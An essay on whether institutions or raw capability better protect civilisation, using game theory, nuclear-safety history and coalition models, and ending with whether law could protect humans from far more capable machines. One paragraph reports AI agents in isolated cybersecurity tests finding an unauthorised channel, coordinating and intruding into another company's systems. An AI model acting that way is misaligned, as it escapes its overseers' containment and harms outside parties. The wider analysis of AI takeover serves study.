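# Whether institutions matter more than raw capability for civilisational safety

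## What does it mean to say that institutions matter more than capability?

Political theorists, economists and researchers who study catastrophic risk have all asked whether institutions matter more than raw capability for civilisational safety, meaning a society's protection from collapse, extinction or permanent domination by one ruler or group. Some writers think safety depends mainly on strong institutions and people's habit of cooperating, while others think it depends mainly on power, meaning what the strongest people, states or machines can do and what they want. This is an old debate about kings and constitutions, and it has returned because some researchers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to produce agents stronger than any that existing rules have had to restrain.

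Finland's first nuclear power plant, Loviisa, illustrates the idea. Finland was a small country that had never run a nuclear plant, and it bought the reactors from the Soviet Union, a superpower with a large nuclear industry. The turbines and generators are also Soviet, but according to the plant's operator, Fortum, the safety, control and automation systems came from the West, and the units have a steel containment to hold in radioactive material after an accident. Nuclear Heritage's *Loviisa* attributes the Western instrumentation to newly developed Finnish regulations. Finnish rules, as the country's nuclear regulator STUK later summarised them, require operators to keep safety as high as reasonably achievable at all times.

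A reactor at the Soviet Union's Chernobyl plant exploded in April 1986. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first stressed the operators' conduct. After getting more information, they shifted the emphasis to faulty control rods and safety systems, and also described poor safety regulation and management throughout the Soviet nuclear industry. In the foreword to their revised report (IAEA, 1992), the agency's director general pointed to a lack of feedback from operating experience.

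The pair illustrates the dispute but doesn't settle it. Chernobyl's reactors were a different type, the RBMK, which had no secondary containment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* reports that agency analysts thought a containment would have greatly reduced the release, but that such a structure is hugely expensive. Finland could insist on better equipment only because someone was able to make it.

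### Institutions, habits, capability and safety

The economic historian Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, called institutions "the rules of the game in a society". *Economic Performance through Time* (North 1993), his Nobel lecture, describes them as made up of formal constraints such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and the way people enforce both. An institution, then, is a lasting set of rules that people expect one another to follow and that someone enforces. North distinguished institutions from organisations such as parliaments, firms and health ministries, which are the players that act under those rules.

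An institution need not be good to meet this definition. North thought that people with bargaining power create formal rules largely to serve themselves, and remarked that a society whose rules reward piracy will get pirate organisations. So the dispute is about institutions that restrain dangerous conduct or organise protection against it.

Writing down a rule does not create an institution. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) review about twenty years of mostly unsuccessful attempts by aid programmes to establish the rule of law in poor and post-communist countries, usually by introducing the laws and courts of stable democracies. They explain the rule of law as an equilibrium, a pattern that lasts because each person's conduct makes sense given what everyone else does. In their model, ordinary people enforce the rules by refusing to deal with offenders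 or by damaging their reputation. People will do this only if they expect others to join in and everyone agrees on what counts as an offence. A country can copy a legal code without its people coming to expect this of each other.

Cooperative habits are the trust, norms and routines that lead people to keep agreements without being forced to. The boundary between these habits and informal institutions is gradual. A trader who deals honestly because cheats lose their customers is responding to an institution, while one who deals honestly with a stranger whom nobody in town will meet again is acting from habit.

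Capability is the ability of a person, company, state or machine to achieve its aims, whether through intelligence, technology, wealth or force. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish what a system is capable of from its power, "the ability to modify one's environment". Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. To guard against a dangerous machine, people can therefore try to keep a capable system from gaining power, or try to ensure that a powerful one does not act against them.

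A society's capability also differs from that of any one member, partly because of its institutions. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, nominally in isolation. They found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and achieved results that isolated agents would probably not have reached. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, to get information about the tests. Coordination and shared conventions produced the gain without the individual agents having to become more able, and the same coordination turned the group towards purposes that nobody had assigned. Törnberg therefore treats a group's collective capability and its collective alignment, meaning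 whether its activity serves the purposes people have set for it, as separate things to measure. Anyone who credits a society's safety to its capability has to specify whether they mean the capability of its strongest member or of the whole society, because the latter depends partly on rules.

Which kind of strength counts depends on the danger. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which individual contributions *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ can combine into a level of protection *X* that everyone shares:

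- summation: *X* = *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest link: *X* = min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- best shot: *X* = max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

Scott Barrett sorts global problems in much the same way, and *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives examples. Diverting an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because one able and willing state is enough. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because it takes every country. Slowing climate change lies in between. Capability alone may not be enough for best-shot dangers, however. Hirshleifer found that voluntary contributions fall further short under the best-shot rule than under summation, and Anomaly supplies a reason: each state that could pay would rather another state did. The shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule, because anyone who holds back lowers the level for everyone, including themselves.

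Civilisational safety means a low chance, over a given period, that a society suffers collapse, extinction or permanent domination. The period matters because small risks accumulate. A constant extinction risk of 1 per cent a century leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred centuries (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). *The Time of Perils* (2025) therefore ties long-run survival to a fall in the risk, because if it stays high, civilisation is unlikely to last very long whatever people do. Safety also differs from prosperity. North's evidence concerns why some economies grow and others stagnate, and rules that are excellent for growth might do nothing about a dangerous invention, or might hasten it.

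### Four claims under one slogan

Someone who says that institutions matter more than capability may mean any of the following:

1. Differences in institutions explain more of the past differences in safety between societies than differences in capability do.
2. An extra unit of effort does more good if it goes into institutions.
3. Good institutions can make up for powerful agents whom nobody can trust.
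4. Capability cannot make up for bad institutions.

Testing the claim about the past requires comparing how similar hazards affect societies with equal wealth and technology but different rules, or societies with similar rules but unequal wealth. Clean cases are scarce because wealth and good institutions tend to occur together and each helps to produce the other. Whether institutions or wealth explains more also depends on which societies are compared. Among countries that can all afford flood defences, wealth will explain little of the difference in deaths, because it hardly affects who has defences. If the comparison also includes countries that cannot afford them, wealth will explain more of the difference.

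Even if the historical claim is true, it doesn't settle where to spend the next pound. That also depends on how much a given sum would improve an institution, and how much the improvement would lower the risk. Hadfield and Weingast describe how donors spent billions of dollars on rule-of-law assistance while the basic question of how to create legal order where there is none remained unanswered. If institutions are decisive but nobody knows how to build them, the money might do more good in a vaccine laboratory. Deciding where to spend it requires evidence about what particular programmes cost, what they changed, and how much others already spend on the same thing.

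The claim that good institutions can make up for untrustworthy agents is an old one. The philosopher Karl Popper wanted institutions that would keep even bad rulers from doing too much damage. Supporters of the claim need cases in which rules restrained a party that was able and inclined to do harm. *Institutions* (North, 1991) offers one. Lenders and property owners could not rely for long on a ruler's self-restraint, because wars kept emptying the treasury, but after 1688 England restrained the crown by making Parliament supreme. However, a king depends on soldiers and taxpayers, so the case is weak evidence about an agent that depends on nobody. A single takeover by such an agent, under rules that everyone had thought good, would refute the general claim.

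Stephen Casper's *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* uses nuclear technology to support the claim that capability cannot make up for bad institutions. Nuclear technology can produce energy or destroy cities, depending on what its users want. The technical problem of making it do what they want is nearly solved, yet the danger of nuclear war remains, which Casper attributes to institutions. A counterexample would be a danger that technology removed despite bad government, and asteroids come close to providing one. If a corrupt state with unreliable courts deflected an asteroid headed for Earth, everyone would live. So the claim seems too strong for best-shot dangers, where one successful effort protects everyone. It is more plausible where the protective technology is itself a threat.

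A person can accept that capability never makes up for bad institutions and still deny that good institutions make up for untrustworthy agents. Many AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, seem to hold both views. One of them, replying to *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, objected that people in the field do not generally think a technical solution is enough, and that they talk about governance and competitive races all the time.

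### Substitutes and complements

Much of the disagreement depends on whether institutions and capability are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if having more of one makes extra units of the other less useful, and complements if it makes them more useful. In an epidemic, for example, suppose institutions work with probability *i* and capability works, independently, with probability *k*. If quarantine rules or a new drug could each stop the outbreak alone, the two are substitutes, and the chance of safety is 1 − (1 − *i*)(1 − *k*). If the only remedy is a vaccine that scientists must invent and the public must then agree to take, they are complements, and the chance of safety is *i* × *k*.

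| How they combine | Institutions | Capability | Chance of safety | With 5 points more on institutions | With 5 points more on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 90% | 50% | 95% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Either is enough | 50% | 90% | 95% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Both must work | 90% | 50% | 45% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| Both must work | 50% | 90% | 45% | 49.5% | 47.5% |

Where either is enough, it pays to strengthen whichever is already the more reliable. Extra institutional reliability helps only when capability fails, which in the top row happens half the time; extra capability helps only when institutions fail, one time in ten. Where both must work, it pays to repair the weaker. So two people can agree on every fact about a country's laws and laboratories and still give opposite advice, because they picture the danger differently. And if they agree on the picture, the advice changes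 when the starting point does. (The table treats all five-point gains as equally cheap. In practice going from 90 to 95 usually costs more than going from 50 to 55.)

Neither formula accounts for capability that does harm. Suppose a society puts 4 units of capability into protecting people and 6 into endangering them. The balance is −2, and doubling its capability without changing the split makes it −4. If 6 units protect and 4 endanger, the same doubling takes the balance from +2 to +4. Whether more capability is good or bad depends on how people use it. That depends partly on the rules they live under and partly on what they want, and here the two sides disagree again.

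### The prisoner's dilemma

Good intentions are not always enough, even among agents of equal strength. In a social dilemma, each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everybody does. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation interested in game theory for its bearing on nuclear strategy. Suppose two neighbouring countries each decide, once, whether to report disease outbreaks promptly. Reporting costs a country 1 unit in lost trade and saves its neighbour 2. If each starts with 1 unit, the payoffs are the same as those *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses in its experiments with AI agents. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the country choosing the row.

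| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 3 instead of 2 if the neighbour cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the neighbour defects, so it is the better choice either way. Two countries that reason like this end with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Mutual defection is also the only outcome from which neither gains by changing course alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the general condition as *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, where *T* is the temptation to defect alone (3), *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation (2), *P* is the punishment for mutual defection (1), and *S* is the payoff of the lone cooperator (0). The players need not be selfish, since two charities with different causes would face the same dilemma if the payoffs measured progress towards their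 causes.

North's account, in which effective institutions raise the benefits of cooperating or the costs of defecting, fits this table. Suppose someone fines each defector an amount *f*. Defecting now yields 3 − *f* or 1 − *f*, against 2 or 0 for cooperating, so cooperation is better in both cases once *f* is greater than 1. If the enforcer catches defectors only with probability *p*, the expected fine *pf* has to exceed 1. A cooperative habit has the same effect if a country's officials would feel more than 1 unit of shame at hiding an outbreak.

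Greater capability does not by itself remove the dilemma. Suppose both countries grow stronger and every payoff doubles. Each country still does better by defecting, and because the gain from defecting is now 2, a fine of 1.5 that used to be enough no longer deters either of them. Greater intelligence may not help either. Tewolde and colleagues tested recent AI models in single-round games of this kind, and all of them defected throughout, whether large or small, with or without explicit reasoning. Real societies often have advantages that this simple version leaves out. North observed that cooperation is easy when the same few players meet repeatedly and know each other's record, but hard among many strangers who meet once.

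### Who holds what

The main camps differ over which part of this game to change. Those who put law first would change the penalties. They include the economist Robin Hanson, who argues in *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) that a shared law matters more than whether powerful agents have the right values. Those who put alignment first would change what the players want, because they doubt that anyone could penalise a misaligned AI far more capable than its enforcers. Optimists about knowledge expect societies to learn and invent their way out of danger, if they do so fast enough. Believers in a guardian, from Thomas Hobbes onwards, want one power strong enough to make everybody comply. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that civilisation would need ubiquitous real-time surveillance to have a general defence against inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. Another camp, which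 includes Narayanan and Kapoor, would rather spread power out so that no player grows too strong for the others to restrain.

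## How can rules hold back an agent stronger than anyone else?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant thought that people could live in peace under law without being good. In the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, part of a 1795 essay, he answered critics who said that only a nation of angels could keep a republic going. He wrote that the problem of organising a state can be solved "even for a race of devils, if only they are intelligent". Each devil wants laws because it needs them to survive, but secretly wants to be exempt from them. A good constitution sets the devils' selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behave as if they had none. Kant also thought that good morals come from a good constitution, not the other way round.

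He left open how the devils would keep one another in line. Game theorists and economists have since worked out several ways, all of which require the other devils to be able to make an offender worse off. That is easy enough when the devils are equals but harder when one is much stronger than the rest.

### The chance of meeting again

Selfish agents may cooperate simply because they expect to meet again. Take the two neighbouring countries with disease outbreaks to report, which get 2 each if both report, 1 each if both conceal, and 3 for concealing alone. Suppose that after each round there is a probability δ of another. Each country reports for as long as the other always has, and after a single concealment it never reports again. The expected payoffs are then:

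- keep reporting: 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ)
- conceal now: 3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

Reporting is at least as good as concealing when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. In general prisoner's dilemma notation, this is δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). A country that conceals gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later round, so concealing stops being worthwhile once the countries can expect at least one later round on average. At δ = 0.9, reporting is worth 20 and concealing 12. Concealing is worth more at δ = 0.2, 3.25 against 2.5, so cooperation collapses.

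This arrangement works even if neither country has moral scruples and no court can enforce it. It also holds up better than a fixed fine as payoffs grow. If every payoff doubles, the threshold for δ stays at 1/2, because the punishment is the loss of benefits that have also doubled.

Unequal growth can end this kind of agreement, because the stronger party keeps it only while the weaker one can withdraw something the stronger one values. Suppose one country becomes so good at detecting foreign outbreaks by itself that a breakdown lowers its payoff by only 0.25 a round. Its payoff from mutual concealment is then 1.75, and it will keep reporting only if δ is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1.75) = 0.8. If a breakdown doesn't lower its payoff at all, no value of δ is high enough.

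Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each country expects the other always to conceal, concealing is still its best choice. If both know which round is the last, both will conceal in it. Neither then has a reason to report in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### Law as pooled power

A weak victim has little to withhold from an attacker, so it needs outsiders to protect it. Without law, whichever coalition is currently strongest can take what it likes from everyone else. Coalitions shift and fighting uses up resources, so nearly everyone would gain by ending it. We can think of law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is attacked. An attacker who is stronger than any one victim then faces the whole group.

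This gives a threshold. Let *s* be the power of the strongest agent, *r* the combined power of everyone else, and *q* the share of that combined power that actually turns up to resist. The group can restrain the strongest agent if

*q* × *r* > *s*.

Suppose the strongest agent has power *s* = 10 and everyone else has a combined power of *r* = 12. The others can hold it back only if *q*, the share of their power they use against it, is more than five sixths. Institutions mainly affect *q*, by telling people when to act and giving them reason to think that others will. Capability sets *s* and *r*. Institutions and capability are complements here because the power used against the strongest agent is *q* times *r*. If *s* is greater than *r*, the others fail even when they all act.

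A majority could rob a minority, but one reason for the group to keep its promise is that plotting is dangerous. Conspirators have to recruit people who together hold more than half of all the power in society, without being reported. Each person they approach risks punishment for joining, or even for keeping quiet, and the more people they approach, the more likely they are to be caught.

Fear of setting a precedent also deters them. Suppose there are ten agents of equal power and six of them rob the other four. Everyone has now seen that this works, so four of the six can rob the other two, then three of those four can rob the fourth, and two of those three can rob the third, leaving two who are evenly matched. If chance decides who is left out each time, each of the original six has a one in three chance of being among the final two, which gives anyone who foresees this a reason not to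 join the first robbery.

Neither reason depends on kindness, and both can hold even if most people are nearly powerless, as long as there are many powerful agents who would find it hard to conspire. But a sharp social division, such as caste, weakens both. People on the stronger side can guess that others on their side will join an attack, so they need less secret recruiting. They may also believe that the robbery won't spread to their own side, which makes the precedent less frightening.

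It is hard to tell how much these incentives protect people in real societies. Majorities rarely take left-handed people's property, but that may be partly because most people would be ashamed to. Hated minorities are a better test, because sympathy gives them little protection, and their treatment has often been terrible. Whether the incentives would still protect people among much more capable machines depends partly on whether shame and sympathy provide more of today's protection than they seem to.

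### A ruler who buys off half the citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A limit on government lasts only if it is in officials' own interest to respect it, which it is when they expect citizens to resist together. But citizens differ in what they gain and lose from any particular abuse, so they find it hard to agree on when to resist. A ruler can also weaken resistance by paying some citizens to stay at home.

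Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a numerical version of Weingast's game. A ruler faces two citizens and can take from either or both. In each seizure, the victim loses 6 units and the ruler gains 3, because half is destroyed. A seizure fails only if both citizens resist, and a citizen who resists loses 1 unit whether or not the seizure fails. The ruler can also divide and conquer by robbing one citizen and giving 1 of the 3 units to the other.

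The bribe works in a single round. The favoured citizen gains 1 by accepting it and would lose 1 by resisting, so a selfish one doesn't resist. The victim can predict this and doesn't resist either.

Weingast solved this by repeating the game. Suppose everyone expects that once either citizen lets a seizure pass, the ruler will rob both for ever and nobody will resist again. A favoured citizen who stays quiet then gains 2 today (the bribe plus the saved cost of resisting) but loses 6 in every later round. Resisting is worthwhile if 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means the discount factor δ must be at least 1/4. If both citizens are at least that patient, the ruler expects them to resist and leaves them alone.

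That is a low bar, but the same game has a much worse outcome that is just as stable, in which the ruler robs the same citizen in every round and neither citizen resists. Repetition also helps the ruler. Cason and Mui point out that a ruler can remember who resisted and make that person the next victim, a strategy Weingast had not considered. A favoured citizen who is willing to help the victim may then hold back, for fear that the victim will not help in return.

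They tested this on 378 participants in repeated games at two universities, with real money and neutral labels such as "Person 1" for the ruler. In one version, the experimenter rolled an eight-sided die after each round and ended the game on an 8, so the chance of another round was 7/8, far above the 1/4 that the theory requires. Repetition reduced divide-and-conquer compared with one-off games, but the rulers still chose it at least half the time.

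The rulers also retaliated. In nine of the eight-round games where seizures became the norm, the ruler opened with divide-and-conquer and only the favoured citizen resisted. In eight of those nine, the ruler targeted that citizen next. Resistance could still work. In 30 games the ruler tried divide-and-conquer and later gave up seizures, and in 26 of them the favoured citizen had resisted. When the experimenters reshuffled the citizens' labels every round, so that the ruler could not tell who had resisted, favoured citizens resisted significantly more often.

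Private, non-binding messages between citizens about whether they intended to resist substantially reduced divide-and-conquer, and they coordinated resistance better than the record of past resistance did. An earlier study of one-off games, *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (Cason and Mui, 2007), found that rulers seized nothing in 7 per cent of cases when citizens could not communicate, and in 25 to 37 per cent when they could. Rulers who could read the messages used them to choose their victims.

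Real citizens usually belong to parties, unions or firms, so experiments on individual students might be misleading. In Cason and Mui (2015), *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, each player was a group that had to reach a joint decision, and the rates of resistance and divide-and-conquer were the same as with individuals. The stakes were still small, and no ruler could jail anyone. The experiments do show that people may fail to restrain a ruler even when they have the power and the incentive to do so, because they cannot tell what the others will do.

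### Public rules and private punishment

Citizens can learn from private messages who is willing to act, but they also need to agree on what to act against. A public rule can settle that even if nobody has the job of enforcing it. *What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2011) shows this with a model in which a seller trades repeatedly with two buyers. The buyers pay in advance, and the seller can sometimes save money by delivering badly. No court can fine the seller, so the buyers can only respond by refusing to buy.

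Suppose the price is 10 and a proper delivery costs the seller 6, so an honest sale earns 4. By cheating one buyer the seller saves 6. If only that buyer stays away in the next round, the seller loses 4 and has come out ahead. If both stay away, the seller loses 8 and would have done better to deliver. (This ignores the discount for waiting. With a discount factor δ, price *P* and delivery cost *c*, a joint boycott is both necessary and sufficient when δ*P*/(1 + δ) < *c* < 2δ*P*/(1 + 2δ).)

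The buyers may not agree on what counts as cheating. One cares about late delivery and the other about packaging, and neither can fully explain their standards to the other. So they need what Hadfield and Weingast call a common logic, a public way of sorting conduct into wrongful and not wrongful. Village elders, a merchants' guild or a body of judges could supply it, even if they had no power to punish.

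Coordination starts when a buyer who has seen a wrongful delivery stops buying and announces the rule the seller has broken. The second buyer joins in the next round if the rule covers enough of the wrongs they fear. From then on, the seller expects a joint boycott for any breach and delivers properly. The first buyer gives up two rounds of purchases and the second only one, so the first needs a rule that fits their own standards more closely, but not so closely that the second refuses to join.

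Each buyer will also punish a wrong done to the other by not buying for a round, because this preserves their own protection. A buyer who keeps purchasing after a breach shows that the rule no longer serves them. The other buyer concludes that joint boycotts are over and stops taking part, and the seller can then cheat both.

From this, Hadfield and Weingast derive several features that people usually admire in law, without assuming that anyone in the model values fairness. The rule has to be stable, because otherwise buyers could not use today's boycott to predict tomorrow's. It has to be open to new kinds of complaint, because circumstances change. It also has to be general, because a buyer would not support a rule that protected only the other buyer. They list medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California among the places that seem to have had legal order without a central enforcer.

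The rule protects only those whose help is needed to enforce it. If a third buyer's boycott is unnecessary, the other two have no reason to choose a rule that covers that buyer. Hadfield and Weingast give the example of a peasant among members of an elite, whose law can be perfectly general among themselves and still ignore the peasant. Their seller also never tries to bribe one of the buyers, as Cason and Mui's rulers did very successfully.

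### When nobody can make a binding promise

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, examines how far the balance of power would protect people who had no reliable rules at all. In its model, agents know exactly how powerful each of them is. Any group with more than half the power held by those still in the game can throw out the others, who lose everything and never return. The survivors share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each agent wants first to survive and then to share with few others. No agent can make a binding promise to stop throwing others out.

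The agents therefore have to look ahead. A group is stable if no smaller group inside it both holds more than half of its power and is itself stable. One can find the stable groups by starting with the smallest. A single agent is stable, but two agents of unequal power are not, because the stronger holds more than half and will throw out the weaker.

| Powers | Strongest | All others combined | Who remains |
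|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 5 | 7 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 10 | 12 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 10 | 13 | 4, 7, 10 |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | 13 | 12 | 13 |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | 20 | 22 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 |

If three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could together remove the third. But if the agents with powers 3 and 4 removed the strongest, the agent with power 4 could then remove the agent with power 3, and would do so. The weaker partner in every pair would be removed next in the same way, so it refuses to join and all three agents stay.

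If an agent with a power of 10 joins agents 3, 4 and 5, the other three will remove it even though it is the strongest. They have a combined power of 12, which is enough to win, and they can trust each other afterwards because the three of them form a stable group, as just shown. Agent 10 might try to save itself by offering agents 4 and 5 a partnership against agent 3. But once agent 3 had gone, agent 10 would outweigh the other two by 10 to 9 and could remove them both. It could promise not to, but they would have no way to enforce the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself to a promise that it will later want to break.

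If four agents have strengths of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the other three remove the weakest. Agents 2, 4 and 7 have a combined strength of 13, so they could defeat agent 10, but agent 7 would then outweigh the other two by 7 to 6. Agents 2 and 4 therefore refuse to join that alliance. Agents 4, 7 and 10 form a stable group because none of them outweighs the other two, and if two of them removed the third, the stronger would then remove the weaker. They do not need agent 2, and each gets a larger share without it.

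If the agent with strength 10 in the second group had strength 13 instead, it would rule alone. The others could still trust each other, but their combined strength of 12 would no longer be enough to stop it.

When five agents have strengths of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, nobody is removed. The four weaker agents have a combined strength of 22, enough to remove agent 20, but only if agent 10 joins them. Agent 10 refuses because agents 3, 4 and 5 would then remove it. Agent 20 cannot find partners for an attack either, because once any of the four was gone, agent 20 would be stronger than the remaining three combined and could remove them too.

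Shared restraint can therefore bind an agent that is stronger than any other single agent, but not one that is stronger than all the others combined. An agent weaker than the others combined may still go unrestrained. Agent 10 is in this position in both groups of four, and the others remove it in one group but join it against the weakest agent in the other.

The arrangement can also be very fragile. In the group of five, if agent 3 dies, the other three weaker agents have a total of 19, and agent 20 takes over without anyone turning treacherous or breaking a custom. Losing agent 4, 5 or 10 would have the same result. A sudden shift in relative power could too, if it made the strongest agent more powerful than the others combined.

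Foresight gives more protection than the earlier example of ten equal agents suggested, but it doesn't protect everyone. Under these rules, a group of four equals is stable, while groups of five, six or seven are not, because four of their members would throw out the rest. Eight equals are stable because any majority that removed the others would itself be unstable. Eight out of ten equals can therefore safely remove the other two, after which no one else is removed.

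Making it harder to throw agents out can backfire. Suppose removing an agent takes more than two thirds of the power, rather than a bare majority. Agents 4 and 5 are now stable as a pair, because agent 5 has only five ninths of their joint power and cannot remove agent 4. Together they have 9 out of 12, which is enough to throw out agent 3. Under the bare majority rule, agent 3 was safe because agent 4 would have risked being removed by agent 5 afterwards.

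### Courts, councils and shared power

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin leave out binding institutions, which lets them show what power and foresight do on their own. Their model describes a purge in a dictatorship reasonably well, but it is less suited to a society with courts, where an agent that breaks a promise loses more than one ally. Agents in the model cannot build a reputation with those they throw out, because the victims never come back, and the survivors have no public rule to unite around.

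In this model, removing a rival also destroys nothing. If fighting destroyed enough of what there is to share, agents who would otherwise have fought could prefer to keep the peace. In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10, agent 5 gets 5/22 of the total (about 23 per cent) if everyone stays, and 5/12 (about 42 per cent) after agent 10 has gone. If the fight destroyed half of everything, agent 5 would end up with only 21 per cent of the original total and would rather leave agent 10 in place. The same is true of agents 3 and 4.

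Guimaraes and Sheedy (2015), in *Guarding the Guardians*, include the effort of fighting in their model and ask how rulers can be bound by law when nobody stands above them. Everyone in the model starts out identical, and the rulers are whoever holds power. Any group can rebel, including the rulers themselves. Rulers would like to promise that investors can keep their returns, because otherwise nobody will invest. But once the investment exists, the same rulers would gain by breaking the promise and seizing the investment. Guimaraes and Sheedy treat this as a rebellion by the rulers against their own laws.

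Rulers can solve this by admitting more people to power. Every additional ruler has a position to lose if the present order falls, so more people will defend it against both outsiders and colleagues. Even if the new rulers don't care about investors, they protect investors' rights because those rights are part of the arrangement that keeps them in power. Bribes cannot solve the problem, because whatever the rulers pay to one group they must take from another, which then has more reason to rebel.

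Guimaraes and Sheedy's account restores some role for institutions without assuming a higher enforcer, and it changes what we should conclude from the threshold. Power in their account comes with position, rather than belonging to each agent as in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's examples, and incumbents can spread it out before the temptation arises. But they will usually share too little power, because anyone who gets a share of it must also get a share of the income. Rulers therefore leave unprotected some investments that would have made society richer.

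Guimaraes and Sheedy also suggest that capability can produce institutions. When new technology makes long-term investment more profitable, rulers gain more by attracting it, so they have more reason to share power. That would fit the growth of parliaments and independent courts as economies advanced. But secure property may also encourage invention, and Guimaraes and Sheedy acknowledge that a test would have to separate the two effects.

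Human rulers also have reason to accept limits because most of their power depends on other people. Roger Myerson's *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) describes a leader who needs supporters to defeat rivals. They will fight only if they trust the leader to reward them afterwards, and a leader who can cheat them one at a time is hard to trust. A court or council solves this by letting supporters judge together how the leader treats each of them. If the leader cheats one, all can withdraw their support. A leader with such a council can have an advantage over an absolute ruler because people are more willing to fight for someone they can hold to a promise.

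A king may look stronger than the whole of society and still fall well short of the threshold, because the soldiers who make him strong could change sides. Whether *s* is greater than *r* can depend on whether those soldiers are counted with the king or with everyone else. Sharing power might still prevent the rise of an agent that depends on nobody, if those who could create it had to agree first. A council formed afterwards could not restrain the agent by withdrawing support, because the agent would not need any.

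## Would law protect people from far more capable machines?

Robin Hanson thinks people could live safely alongside far more capable machines, as long as both obeyed the same laws. His 2009 argument starts with how someone forced to emigrate would choose a new country. They would look for one with friends in it, suitable work, cheap goods and little crime. They would not choose it because its people were weak or stupid, and they would hardly consult a survey of its people's values. Someone choosing where to retire would care less about work and more about whether the neighbours respected property. Hanson expects people to be in the retiree's position once machines can do nearly everything better than they can.

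The argument has four premises:

1. When people choose a country to retire to, its law matters much more to them than its inhabitants' values.
2. Very capable machines will need law to keep the peace among themselves.
3. The same law will cover people.
4. An economy run by such machines will be so rich that people can live well on a small share of it, if they hold that share securely.

Hanson concludes that people should work mainly on a good shared law and tolerate machines with a wide range of values.

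The first premise is true of retirees partly because people in every country need clean air, food and a bearable climate. Even selfish inhabitants protect these things for themselves, and so unintentionally protect them for foreigners who retire there. Machines may need none of them, so they could forbid theft and murder and still let their factories overheat the planet.

### Whom would the law cover?

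If law is pooled power, machines far more capable than people would supply nearly all of it. They could defend one another's property and leave people unprotected. People already treat animals this way. A farmer's neighbours will help keep a human trespasser off a field, but none of them defends the hares living there when the farmer ploughs it.

Hanson answered this worry a day after the original essay, in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. He argues that the rest of society could rob or kill today's retirees but doesn't, because of the difficulty and risk of plotting and the fear of setting a precedent. Plotting is harder and riskier when the victims are well integrated, because they would hear of the plan early, retaliate against whoever proposed it and suggest other targets. Hanson sees no more reason for machines to exterminate people than for people to exterminate everyone over 100,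 provided the machines stay integrated with society, gain power gradually and keep the law at each step.

Retirees, however, have an advantage that people would lack, because nearly everyone hopes to grow old but no machine will become human. A machine that expects a better model next year might still worry about the precedent set by robbing people, since it will soon be obsolete too. But it will see the danger only if it thinks of people as the first obsolete group rather than a separate kind of being.

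An obvious line between humans and machines would therefore be dangerous for the same reasons as a division by caste. People would be safer if the line were hard to find because there were many kinds of machine, some mixtures of human and machine, and plenty of trade and friendship between humans and machines. Separate courts or laws would make the line obvious.

Hanson had made a similar point in a 1994 essay about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. Short people could rise up and kill tall people, but they live among tall people and count them as friends. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted uploads to live, work, lend and sell under the same institutions as everyone else, and warned against banishing them, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. This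 advice may only partly apply to machines built from scratch, because an upload would start with human memories and friends.

Integration has failed to protect people even from other humans. The Portuguese Inquisition went after rich merchants from families that had converted from Judaism, even though they were central to the country's trade. It seized their assets and used the money to find more victims, and foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portugal. The first seizures led to others, as Hanson's argument predicts, but that prospect did not deter the Inquisition.

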